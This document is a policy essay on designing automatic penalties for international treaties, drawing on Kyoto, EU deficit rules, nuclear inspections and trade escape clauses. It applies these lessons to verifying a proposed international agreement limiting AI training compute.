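Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights, in April 2008, when the branch found that its system for estimating emissions was inadequate. The branch restored the rights in November, after Greece had repaired the system. Bulgaria, Croatia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine later lost and regained their rights in the same way. The suspensions worked much as the drafters intended, perhaps because the violations were easy to fix and the penalty did little harm to other countries. The branch also opened a case against Canada in 2008, because its electronic register of allowances was not ready on time. It dropped the case once Canada had finished the register, so the decision is little evidence of favouritism.

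### Canada leaves

Canada's emissions were a much bigger problem, because it had promised to cut them to 6% below their 1990 level, and by 2010 they were more than 15% above the 1990 level. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the Protocol, and said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign allowances. The Protocol let any party leave on a year's notice, so Canada's withdrawal took effect in mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the period covered by its cap ended. The other parties did not finish the accounts for that period until 2015, so the branch never had an excess to penalise.

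The penalty was weak even against a country that stayed in the treaty. Suppose a country was allowed to emit 500 million tonnes and emitted 600 million. It would lose 130 million tonnes, 1.3 times the excess, from its allowance for the next period. But it would also help negotiate that allowance, and could ask for 130 million tonnes more than it needed. It could also refuse to accept any cap for the next period, as Japan and Russia did, which left no allowance to deduct from.

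Canada did not intend to accept another cap, so it could have stayed in the Protocol and ignored the deduction. By leaving, it escaped the duty to buy allowances and avoided a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Its government evidently thought this was worth the criticism Canada got for being the first country to pull out.

Withdrawal is a particular problem for treaties with burdensome obligations. Yang points out that expelling a violator from such a treaty frees it from those obligations, and that a state can use withdrawal to punish an institution that depends on it. The Soviet Union could threaten to leave the UN in 1964 because few members wanted a UN without it. Canada produced only about 2% of the world's emissions, so its exit did less damage to the Kyoto Protocol.

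The strongest states can also stay out from the start. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Hovi and Skodvin's *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties* (2017) draws on five treaties and 14 interviews with practitioners and experts to explain such choices. Their hypothesis is that the United States favours enforcement when it will change other countries' behaviour a lot and its own only a little, and opposes it when the reverse is true. They suggest that the same logic probably applies to other countries. If so, a powerful state is most likely to accept an automatic penalty that it doesn't expect to incur.

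Most countries that accepted Kyoto's caps kept to them. Igor Shishlov and colleagues calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first period complied, nine of them only by using allowances or credits from abroad. The collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc and the recession of 2008 made the caps easier to meet, so not much of this compliance can be attributed to the enforcement branch. But Japan, one of the nine and a much larger economy than Canada, paid to comply when it could have left.

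### Five ways out

States escaped penalties at different points in the process, and drafters can make each escape harder.

| Way out | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the finding | The UN Assembly held no votes, so nobody ruled on the Soviet Union's right to one | A named official has to publish the finding by a fixed date |
| Suspend the procedure | EU ministers put the French and German cases on hold | The next step begins unless a large majority votes to stop it |
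| Set the penalty at zero | Spain and Portugal | The treaty sets a minimum penalty |
| Leave | Canada | A long notice period, and penalties that survive withdrawal |
| Stay just under the limit | The United States in 2026 | A penalty that starts small at a low threshold and grows |

The EU's experience suggests that when governments lose one way of avoiding a penalty, they turn to another. The 2011 law made it hard for ministers to stop a fine, and in the first case under that law the Commission set the fine at zero. If the law had required a minimum fine, the ministers might have avoided finding that Spain and Portugal had failed to act. A state with no other way to avoid a penalty can still withdraw, and a treaty that attaches severe consequences to withdrawal may attract fewer members. Drafters therefore can't just apply every remedy in the table at once. They may do better to allow the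 least harmful way out, such as a reduced penalty that somebody has to justify in public.

### What an open exception costs

None of these rules forced a great power to accept its full penalty, but avoiding it was slow, public and difficult. The Assembly gave up most of a session's normal business to spare the Soviet Union. EU ministers held a recorded vote, lost a court case and renegotiated the Pact. Canada had to announce its departure a year ahead. By contrast, the IAEA's Board had no fixed penalty to set aside for South Korea's nuclear experiments, and it closed the matter with a summary by its chair.

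Exceptions also weaken the rule for later cases. After 1965 other members could hardly object in principle when the United States withheld money for UN activities it disliked, a practice Chen dates to 1980. Goldberg had already put the justification on record, though Congress had its own reasons and might have withheld the money anyway.

Breaking a rule therefore did some harm to all these governments, though less than punishing a great power or accepting the penalty would have done. That harm may have been enough to discourage smaller breaches. The economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender tested this for the EU's deficit limit in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018). They estimated what deficits would have been without the limit, and found that it drew governments towards 3%, even though none had ever paid a fine for exceeding it. There were fewer very large deficits, but also fewer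 large surpluses.

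## How often would an automatic trigger punish a state that has not cheated?

Nobody disputed that France and Germany had borrowed too much, or that the Soviet Union had not paid for the Congo force. But inspectors who have to measure or infer what a state is doing will sometimes make mistakes. They may report a violation by a state that has complied, which is a false positive, or miss a real violation. A council can reject a doubtful finding, but the drafters of an automatic penalty have to decide beforehand how many errors of each kind they can accept.

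### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

Suppose the inspectors in the invented solvent treaty estimate a country's yearly output with a standard error of 5 tonnes, so that about two thirds of their estimates fall within 5 tonnes of the true amount. One country makes 100 tonnes, the most the treaty allows, and another makes 112.

| Estimate that sets off the alarm | Chance of accusing the country that makes 100 tonnes | Chance of catching the country that makes 112 tonnes |
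|---|---|---|
| Above 105 tonnes | 16% | 92% |
| Above 110 tonnes | 2.3% | 66% |
| Above 115 tonnes | 0.1% | 27% |

With the same instruments, inspectors can accuse fewer innocent countries only if they also catch fewer guilty ones. Better instruments reduce both kinds of error. If the standard error were 2.5 tonnes, inspectors who set the alarm at 105 tonnes would accuse the innocent country 2.3% of the time and almost always catch the guilty one.

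Nuclear inspectors make this choice when they check whether material is missing from a plant. They commonly set the alarm at two or three standard errors, like the 110 and 115 tonnes in the table. (The extra CFC-11 emissions that scientists traced to eastern China would have set off an alarm at two standard errors but not at three.)

A country can also reduce its risk of a false alarm by staying below its limit. At 95 tonnes, its risk under the 110-tonne alarm drops from 2.3% to 0.1%, but it gives up 5 tonnes that the treaty allows. A country can't do this under a complete ban, such as the one on nuclear tests, because the limit is already zero.

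### How far to trust an alarm

An alarm is only as believable as the test and the suspicion behind it. Suppose that 1% of checks meet a real violation, and that the test catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 1% of compliant cases. In 10,000 checks there are 100 violations, of which the test catches 90. It also raises 99 false alarms among the 9,900 compliant cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is right is

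(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48.

According to Carlson, international fact-finders usually have to show that a violation is more likely than not. A single alarm from this fairly good test falls just short of that standard.

How often an alarm is false depends heavily on how common cheating is. An alarm is right 91% of the time if one check in ten involves a violation, but only 8% of the time if one in a thousand does. Most alarms under a treaty that deters almost everyone will therefore be false. Governments can also disagree in good faith about the same alarm. A government that thinks a rival cheats in 10% of cases and an ally in 0.1% will believe an alarm about the rival and dismiss an identical one about the ally.

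The number of false alarms also grows with the number of checks. Inspectors who use this test every month at a hundred sites carry out 1,200 checks a year, so they can expect about 12 false alarms even if every country complies. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 5%, which would mean as many as 60 false alarms in the same 1,200 checks. The IAEA can tolerate that many because a statistical alarm only starts an inquiry, but it would be too many under a treaty that imposed a trade ban after each alarm.

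If a finding requires a second, independent alarm, only one compliant case in 10,000 leads to a finding, and a double alarm is right about 99% of the time. False findings at the hundred sites fall to about one every eight years. But the inspectors catch only 81% of violations, because both tests have to detect them.

This works only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a fault that affects both tests, such as a contaminated sample that two laboratories share. About 50 of the 9,900 compliant cases would then produce a double alarm, and only 62% of double alarms would come from actual violations. The tests would still detect 81% of violations, so inspectors would miss as many as they would with independent tests but have much less protection against false alarms.

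### Punishing bad luck

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members can't always tell cheating from bad luck. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) model firms that see the market price but not each other's sales. A low price may mean somebody has secretly sold more than agreed, or just that customers bought less. The firms deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating for a while whenever the price falls below a trigger level.

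If the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but have to fight the price war anyway, because if they excused falls in demand, any firm could cheat and blame low demand.

Arms inspectors face the same difficulty in a model by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A state gains d by cheating undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it, while a compliant state loses f from a false alarm. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a violation, the state complies when

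fα < b(1 − β) − dβ.

With b at 10, d at 4 and f at 2, an alarm set at 115 tonnes in the solvent example would go off too rarely to deter the country making 112 tonnes. An alarm set at 114 tonnes would go off 34% of the time for that country, which is enough to deter it, and only 0.3% of the time for the innocent country. Inspectors don't need to catch most violations if the penalty is large compared with the gain. By the same formula, false alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating.

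Inspectors who decide each time whether to inspect run into time inconsistency. If they expect the state to comply, inspecting brings them only false alarms, so they prefer not to inspect, which gives the state a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that some cheating persists in this situation. If the inspectors can credibly announce that they will always inspect, with a stated false-alarm rate, the state complies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*.

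Once the state complies, every alarm is false, just as every price war in the cartel is a response to a false alarm. A council that judged each alarm on its merits would rightly conclude that the accused state was probably innocent. But if it let every state off for that reason, deterrence would collapse. This is a good argument for automatic penalties, though an uncomfortable one, because it means punishing states that are probably innocent. The argument is weaker when investigators can look again. In both models, the doubtful signal is the only evidence anyone will get, but a treaty can provide for another inspection.

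But more inspections are not always better. Avenhaus also considers a plant where a thorough inspection at the end of the year always reveals any cheating. Extra inspections during the year can reveal it sooner. But if the penalty already outweighs the gain from a full year of cheating, the state complies anyway, and the extra inspections only add false alarms.

Downs, drawing on work with David Rocke, warns that retaliation for an imaginary violation can set off a spiral of counter-retaliation. Tit-for-tat, in which each side answers every apparent violation in kind, is therefore risky when the evidence is poor. Downs would rather require more evidence and then impose a larger penalty than punish every suspicion lightly. But politicians who wait for more evidence risk being accused of ignoring violations. Downs therefore expects governments to take this approach too rarely, and cooperation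 to break down more often than it needs to.

### An earthquake taken for a nuclear test

On 16 August 1997, eleven months after Russia signed the test ban treaty, a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Two days later, the CIA told senior American officials in a bulletin that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon, and the United States complained to Moscow (Smith 1997, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*).

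The tremor had come from under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). A prototype of the treaty's international data centre had located it at sea about an hour later, even though the nearest monitoring station was out of action that day. The seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) concluded that it must have been an earthquake. The water there is about 400 metres deep, and nobody had seen the large drilling operation needed for a test under the seabed.

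The CIA's analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Satellite photographs showed Russian technicians lowering equipment into the ground at the test site, as they had before earlier tests. The tremor came close to 5 a.m. local time, and Russia had usually tested punctually. The analysts discarded the signals from stations in Russia and Sweden because they thought the sensors were badly calibrated. They concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. Somebody then mistakenly put the coordinates of an old nuclear test into the bulletin.

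The photographs and the seismic data were not independent evidence of a test. A Pentagon official told Smith that the activity at the site had left the intelligence agencies "leaning forward and spring-loaded" to conclude that Russia had tested. That expectation probably affected how they read the seismic data. Inspectors of AI companies could face similarly ambiguous evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

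Other governments corrected the mistake faster than the United States did. Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was offshore, and British scientists reported on 11 September that it resembled an earlier earthquake. The American committee behind the bulletin accepted in early September that the tremor had nothing to do with the test site. But in mid-October a White House official still said it was more likely than not an explosion. The CIA (1997) stated on 4 November that the tremor was "almost certainly" not nuclear, but did not decide whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion.

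Under a rule like the Iran snapback, which one government could start by saying it believed another had cheated, an American notice on 18 August would have brought penalties by mid-September. A trigger based on the data centre's location for the tremor would not have fired against Russia. But it would have fired against the United States within a month, because on 12 September an earthquake struck directly under the American test site in Nevada. Seismologists can distinguish earthquakes from explosions by the shape of their waves, but only if a station close enough is working. The full monitoring network would pick up about 20,000 tremors a year. If just 1% of them looked like explosions, there would be 200 false alarms a year to investigate.

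### A tenth of a tonne too much

The 2015 nuclear deal also limited Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium. On 8 November 2016 inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes, above the limit of 130, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). Iran's plant could make 16 tonnes a year, so the excess was about two days' production.

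The doubt was about what the deal required, not about the accuracy of the measurement. In the JCPOA's *Annex I*, which sets out Iran's nuclear commitments, Iran must make heavy water beyond its needs "available for export", and those needs are "estimated to be 130 metric tonnes". Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, called this a soft limit. But before the deal took effect, the parties had agreed that Iran would send anything above 130 tonnes abroad, as the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) records. That agreement makes it harder to treat the figure as only an estimate.

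Iran had already gone over the limit once, reaching 130.9 tonnes in February. In November it shipped out 11 tonnes within 11 days of the inspectors' measurement, and the IAEA verified the cargo at its destination on 6 December. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American government noted that Iran had not tried to hide the excess. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors* (2016), Amano said only that such situations should not happen again.

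Iran and the United States still disagreed over the text in March 2017. Iran argued that it could keep excess heavy water at home until it found a buyer, while the United States insisted that the excess had to leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Takes Stand On Nuclear Deal Provision That Clashes With U.S. View* (2017). An automatic penalty would have forced somebody to decide which reading was right, perhaps after the penalty had begun.

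The IAEA (2019) reported that Iran's stock of heavy water reached 131.5 tonnes in November 2019. The excess was still small, but this time the United States had left the deal and Iran was deliberately scaling back its commitments, according to *Iran accumulates slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water* (2019) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. A trigger based only on tonnage would treat an excess caused by carelessness the same as one caused by a political decision.

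### What it costs to protect the innocent

A tolerance band is the simplest protection. If the deal had allowed an extra 1%, for a total of 131.3 tonnes, both overshoots in 2016 would have fallen within the band and the one in 2019 would have exceeded it. But a state that knows about the band may treat 131.3 tonnes as its real limit. Drafters can allow for this by setting the official limit a little lower.

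They can also start with a mild step that is easy to reverse. Suppose a first alarm brings extra inspectors and a pause in new export licences, and only a second, independent alarm brings the full penalty. If everyone complies at the hundred sites, innocent states face the mild step about 12 times a year and the full penalty about once in eight years. The mild step reaches 90% of violators, whereas the full penalty reaches 81%. The main disadvantage is that a violator gets a warning and may clean up before the second test. The pause should end automatically if the second test finds nothing, so that no council has to vote to lift it.

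The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), gives a reason for caution about graduated penalties. He argues that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is usually less efficient, because it is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. Downs also prefers a high trigger and a heavy penalty. But heavy penalties are the ones governments are least willing to impose on a great power, and extra inspections produce new evidence, which a price war does not. A mild first step therefore seems worthwhile if it leads to a better test, and much less so if it is only a smaller punishment.

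Giving a state time to correct a breach works for cases like the heavy water. A 30-day period would have been just long enough in November 2016, since the inspectors verified the shipment 28 days after they measured the excess. But a state can exceed its limit, correct the breach and then exceed the limit again, as Iran did within nine months. The drafters could let a state correct a breach without penalty only once every few years. They can't offer a correction period for an irreversible breach, such as a nuclear explosion.

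An appeal would have helped Russia, since foreign scientists had supplied good evidence within four weeks. But if the penalty starts only after the appeal, guilty states will appeal and then stall, as governments have done at the WTO. If the penalty starts at once, an innocent state is punished until it wins. A short deadline for the ruling limits both problems, provided the treaty specifies what happens if the judges miss it.

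Finally, the parties could compensate a state that they punished by mistake. RFE/RL reported that Russia demanded an apology after the Novaya Zemlya accusation, but a state that had lost trade would want money. Each month of a mistaken ban would cost Velda up to about $170 million in exports and Korrin up to $1.7 billion. If the accuser had to pay, few governments would dare accuse Korrin. If a common fund paid instead, governments would not have that fear, but they would have less reason to check their evidence before making an accusation.

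### When waiting does more harm than a mistake

Most of these protections take time, which a violator can use. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, L the harm from waiting if the violation is real, and E the harm from acting against an innocent state. Acting at once is better when

pL > (1 − p)E.

L has to be about 1.1 times E if p is 48%, and about 11 times E if p is 8%. A milder first step reduces E, so inspectors can justify acting on weaker evidence.

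L depends on what the violator could do in the meantime. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet the aims of an agreement. For nuclear material, the IAEA bases its deadlines on how quickly a state could make the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium metal, and 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. If plutonium metal went missing, the state could therefore finish the parts well before a 30-day correction period ended.

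The IAEA's safeguards agreements make an exception for such emergencies. The agency normally consults a state before making a special inspection. But according to the IAEA, when action by the state is "essential and urgent", a separate clause lets the Board demand it without delay, even if the state has started a formal dispute.

A suspected nuclear test is less urgent in this sense. If Russia had tested a weapon in August 1997, the explosion would have been over before anyone sent a bulletin, and waiting two months for better data would have added little harm. A treaty could require an immediate search for missing plutonium after a single alarm, but much better evidence before any state is punished for a test.

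## What flexibility do states demand before they accept strict enforcement?

A government that signs a treaty with automatic penalties risks being falsely accused. It also risks finding, years later, that a recession, a war or a change in domestic politics has made a promise it gave in good faith too hard to keep. The more certain the penalty, the more this second risk affects whether governments join and how much they promise.

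Suppose a treaty brings a government benefits worth 5 units a year, but in one year out of ten the government would lose 80 by complying. If a lenient council would let it off with a loss of 20, it can join, break its promise in the bad years and lose 2 a year on average. If an automatic penalty would take 100, it would do better to comply even in a bad year. It would then lose 8 a year on average, more than the treaty's benefits, so it stays out. If the treaty instead let it lawfully suspend its obligation at a loss of 30, it would lose 3 a year on average, so it would join and comply nine years in ten.

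The government could also join and promise less, which would make its commitments easy to keep. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) points out that most WTO members could raise their tariffs significantly without breaking their commitments, and that some could more than double their protection overnight.

*Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements* (Johns 2014) distinguishes an agreement's depth, or how much it demands, from its rigidity, or how hard it is to escape. Both make an agreement less stable, but depth makes full compliance less likely while rigidity makes it more likely. Johns therefore expects deeper agreements to be less rigid than shallower ones with similar benefits.

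The evidence that demanding treaties attract fewer members is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* cites an analysis of a sample of treaties collected by Koremenos, in which agreements with more demanding initial terms also tended to have more members. Governments may set more ambitious terms and recruit more partners for the problems they care about most, which would hide the effect of strictness on membership.

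### Why an escape clause has to cost something

An escape clause is a treaty provision that lets a party lawfully suspend an obligation under stated conditions. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model a trade agreement between two countries whose governments can't predict how hard their own industries will push for protection. In each period, a government can comply, break the agreement, or suspend its obligation and accept a set penalty.

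The table applies this choice to the government in the example, which would lose 100 by breaking the treaty. It adds an ordinary year, in which the government would gain only 2 by not complying, and a rare crisis, in which it would gain 150.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year (gain of 2) | Bad year (gain of 80) | Crisis (gain of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| 30 | Complies | Suspends | Suspends |
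| 120 | Complies | Complies | Breaks the treaty |

If the price of using the escape clause is 1, the government suspends its promise every year. Its partners do the same, and the treaty has no effect. If the price is 120, using the clause costs more than breaching the treaty, so no government uses it and the first crisis ends the agreement. If the price is 30, the government complies in ordinary years, uses the clause in a crisis, and returns to compliance afterward.

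In this model, a government pays publicly without being forced, because paying distinguishes it from a cheat. Its partners accept the suspension because they may need one themselves. An international body only has to confirm the payment, so allies have no vote they could use to protect a friend. However, the model assumes two identical countries. Rosendorff and Milner expect a government that gives in easily to lobbies to want a lower price than one that can resist them, and they leave bargaining between unequal countries to later work. A fixed price would also hurt Velda much more than Korrin.

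The history of trade rules fits the idea that governments use escape clauses more often when doing so has milder consequences for them. Article XIX of the GATT let a member raise trade barriers when imports seriously injured one of its industries, but the exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. Anti-dumping duties gave exporting countries no such right, because the duties rest on a claim that the exporter is selling at unfairly low prices. Members invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the anti-dumping rules over 2,000 times from 1970.

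When governments set up the WTO, they tried to make Article XIX safeguards more attractive by removing the right to retaliate during a safeguard's first three years. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, counts no more than 170 safeguard actions from 1995, or about 11 a year. That was up from three or four a year under the GATT, though the membership had also grown. Governments still used anti-dumping actions, an easier way to escape their commitments, about 13 times as often, with almost 2,200 over the same period.

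States that use an escape clause can also be required to justify doing so. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that compensation came to play only a trivial role under Article XIX. Governments instead had to show that particular circumstances justified their action, and others could challenge them. When the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002, other members took it to the WTO and won, and it dropped the tariffs in December 2003. By then its steel companies had received 21 months of protection, so having to justify an escape does little to restrain a government if nobody reviews the justification until later.

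Rosendorff and Milner treat political pressure as an external shock, while *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* treats it as partly the result of political actors' choices. An industry that knows its government can suspend a promise under enough pressure, for example, has a reason to apply that pressure. Drafters can reduce this problem by allowing suspension only after an event that a lobby can't easily produce, such as a measured surge in imports.

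### Do escape clauses bring states in?

Koremenos (2016) found in *(Re)discovering the continent* that only a third of the sampled treaties have punishment provisions, but 96% have some kind of flexibility. The typical agreement has an end date and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. Over 80% of the economic agreements last for a fixed term, as do just over half of the environmental ones. Governments therefore seem to care more about being able to leave a treaty than to suspend it.

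Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether having an escape option makes states more willing to commit. A government needs its own anti-dumping law and procedures before it can use the WTO's anti-dumping rules, so they compared states with and without such a system. States with one were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

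Cause and effect could run the other way, because a government that plans to join the WTO has a reason to pass an anti-dumping law first. Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining does make states more likely to adopt such laws, but all three results held in a statistical model that allows for this. However, this correction depends on the model's assumptions about why states adopt the laws. A government that favors trade for some other reason might both pass an anti-dumping law and cut its tariffs.

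These states may also have given up less than their lower tariffs suggest. *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* cites several studies suggesting that developing countries used anti-dumping duties partly to make up for the tariffs they had bargained away. Kucik replies that governments would use escape clauses far more often if the clauses were only disguised protection. For example, Turkey signed trade agreements with Slovakia and Hungary in 1998, and the Hungarian agreement put few limits on escape. The parties used an escape clause only once under the two agreements, when Turkey acted against Hungarian plastic pipes. However, two small agreements are weak evidence compared with thousands of anti-dumping actions at the WTO.

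Powerful states may also get more of the flexibility they want. Kucik examined 330 trade agreements signed since 1960 and found that the mix of industries in a country predicts how flexible its agreements are. Industries that compete with imports want commitments that are easy to escape, while exporters want strict limits on their partners' ability to escape. A state's ability to secure the rules its industries prefer depended on whether it had market power over its partners.

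### Exemptions, delays, reservations and exits

The Montreal Protocol requires a state to ask permission for an exemption. After industrialised countries had to stop producing CFCs, the parties could still allow a fixed quantity to be produced for an "essential use". The use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and there had to be no acceptable substitute. A government applied, technical experts reviewed its request, and all the parties decided. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers.

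Requiring states to ask permission for an exemption brings politics back in, because governments that can't soften a penalty for an ally could still vote it a generous exemption. The parties created a similar exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide that industrialised countries had to give up in 2005. That year, the parties let the United States use more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. This may not have been favouritism, since the United States was the largest user, had to justify its requests crop by crop, and received less in later years.

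Developing countries qualified automatically for a ten-year delay under the Montreal Protocol if they consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. Anyone can check that figure, and the delay ends on a known date, so a council has little to argue about. The rule also favours countries with less money to spend on substitutes. But such categories can outlast the conditions that justified them. China still counts as a developing country under the Protocol, though it has become a major producer of the chemicals.

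A state joining a treaty can attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some of the treaty's provisions for that state. In Koremenos's sample, 32% of human rights agreements had reservations attached when they took effect, compared with 1% of economic agreements. States can use reservations to avoid enforcement altogether. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it declared that nobody could take it to the International Court of Justice under the Convention without its specific consent. Yugoslavia tried to do so in 1999 over NATO's bombing campaign, and the court dismissed the case. The Montreal Protocol allows no reservations.

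States can also leave treaties. Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of them. Most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice but no stated reason. Some treaties continue to bind a state after it leaves. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years, and a state that renounces the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound until the war ends. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press both to change, and it later rejoined them.

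### When escape defeats the purpose

A trade partner can wait for a suspension to end. Once the United States dropped its steel tariffs, foreign steel could compete again, although exporters did not recover their lost sales. But a state that suspends an arms treaty for a year and builds a bomb still has the bomb when the suspension ends. A developer that trains an AI model during an exemption also keeps the model afterwards, and can copy it within minutes.

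This may explain why arms control treaties seldom have escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner found none in the treaty limiting anti-missile defences, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles or most of the SALT agreements, although some of these let a party withdraw. They suggest that governments face fewer sudden demands from voters and industries over arms than over trade. Irreversibility seems at least as good an explanation. In their model, the benefit of escaping ends when the suspension does, so a moderate penalty is enough to limit how often governments use the clause. A weapon or an AI model may give its owner an advantage for years. A penalty large enough to cancel that advantage could easily be worse than the consequences of breaking the treaty, in which case no government would use the clause.

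Withdrawal raises the same problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment provisions, lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but nobody can overrule its decision. The notice period is shorter than the usual six or twelve months, even though the treaty covers the most destructive weapons.

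North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said that one more day was enough. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006, having extracted plutonium from reactor fuel it had used while still a party. The treaty did not require it to give up anything when it left.

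*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter terms. The draft was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban large training runs, and a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI chips.

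The surrender matters more than the extra nine months. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or FLOP, the unit in which developers count the computation that goes into a model. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A state that left with 10,000 chips could then reach the limit in

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. A year's notice would give the other parties time to negotiate or prepare, but on the day it expired they would still be three days from a banned model. With only 16 chips, roughly the largest group that the draft allows outside monitored sites, the same run would take about five years.

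A duty to surrender chips would be hard to enforce because it applies only after a government has decided that the treaty no longer serves its interests. Canada did not have to hand anything over when it left the Kyoto Protocol, but a government leaving because it feared a rival's AI would have to give up the equipment it most wanted to keep. The other parties could more easily make it comply if the chips were already where inspectors could reach them, as the draft requires for large groups of chips. Even then, a great power could expel the inspectors.

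Helfer warns that if leaving a treaty is too difficult, states may never agree to it, or many may break it once compliance becomes burdensome. A country that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips would risk losing them if it later changed its mind.

Drafters could offer flexibility on things a state can undo. A government might get extra time to register its chips or repair monitoring equipment, provided the chips stayed switched off in the meantime. The parties could also agree to change a limit for everyone. Scher and colleagues would allow this for their training limits, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. A higher limit would still permit models that nobody could take back, but no state would get a head start by claiming an exemption.

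## Which violations of an AI treaty could be measured well enough to trigger a penalty?

An automatic penalty needs a fact that inspectors can establish without much argument, such as an unpaid bill or the weight of a stock of heavy water. Some promises in an AI treaty would produce such facts, such as a promise to let inspectors into a data centre. It is much harder to establish whether a government has allowed somebody to build an AI that is too capable, which is what the strictest proposals are trying to prevent. Part of verification is therefore turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for an arrangement between the two leading AI powers.

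### Five tests for a trigger

A violation is a good trigger if it passes five tests:

1. Drafters can define it in numbers or plain events. The Montreal Protocol's duty to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" fails this test.
2. Inspectors can observe it before the violator has what it wanted.
3. They can attribute it to a state. Scientists could trace only part of the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China.
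4. They know how often the measurement is wrong, and so how many innocent states the penalty would hit.
5. A state can't easily satisfy the measurement while breaking the promise. Countries reported almost no CFC-11 production in the years when somebody was making it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is specific enough to apply the tests to. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP, and prohibits any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The draft uses the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, as a unit of computing power.

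| Violation | Defined? | Observed in time? | Attributed to a state? | Error rate known? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused access | Yes, with a deadline | Yes | Yes | Errors rare, but excuses disputed | Partly; a state can stall |
| Late declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Errors rare | No; a state can file a false one |
| Undeclared chip cluster | Yes | Only if somebody finds it | Yes, by territory | Few false alarms after a visit; misses unknown | Partly; a state can split it up |
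| Diverted chips | Yes | At the next count | Yes, if states answer for registered chips | Inspectors could measure it | Partly |
| Training above the limit | Yes | Perhaps, at monitored sites | Yes, at monitored sites | Not yet | Not yet |
| Banned research | Only loosely | Rarely | With difficulty | No | No |
| Capability above a limit | Not yet | Only after some training | Yes, for a known model | No | No |

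### Refused access and late declarations

Inspectors need no new technology to tell when someone has refused them entry. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say countries could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that nobody removed any.

The two sides might still argue about whether the state had a good reason for refusing inspectors. When Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites, it said the damage had made access impossible. Drafters could list the acceptable excuses in advance and require a state that uses one to offer an alternative, such as a camera feed, within a few days. A government can also stall by questioning visas or losing keys, so the treaty would need a deadline for granting access, set in hours.

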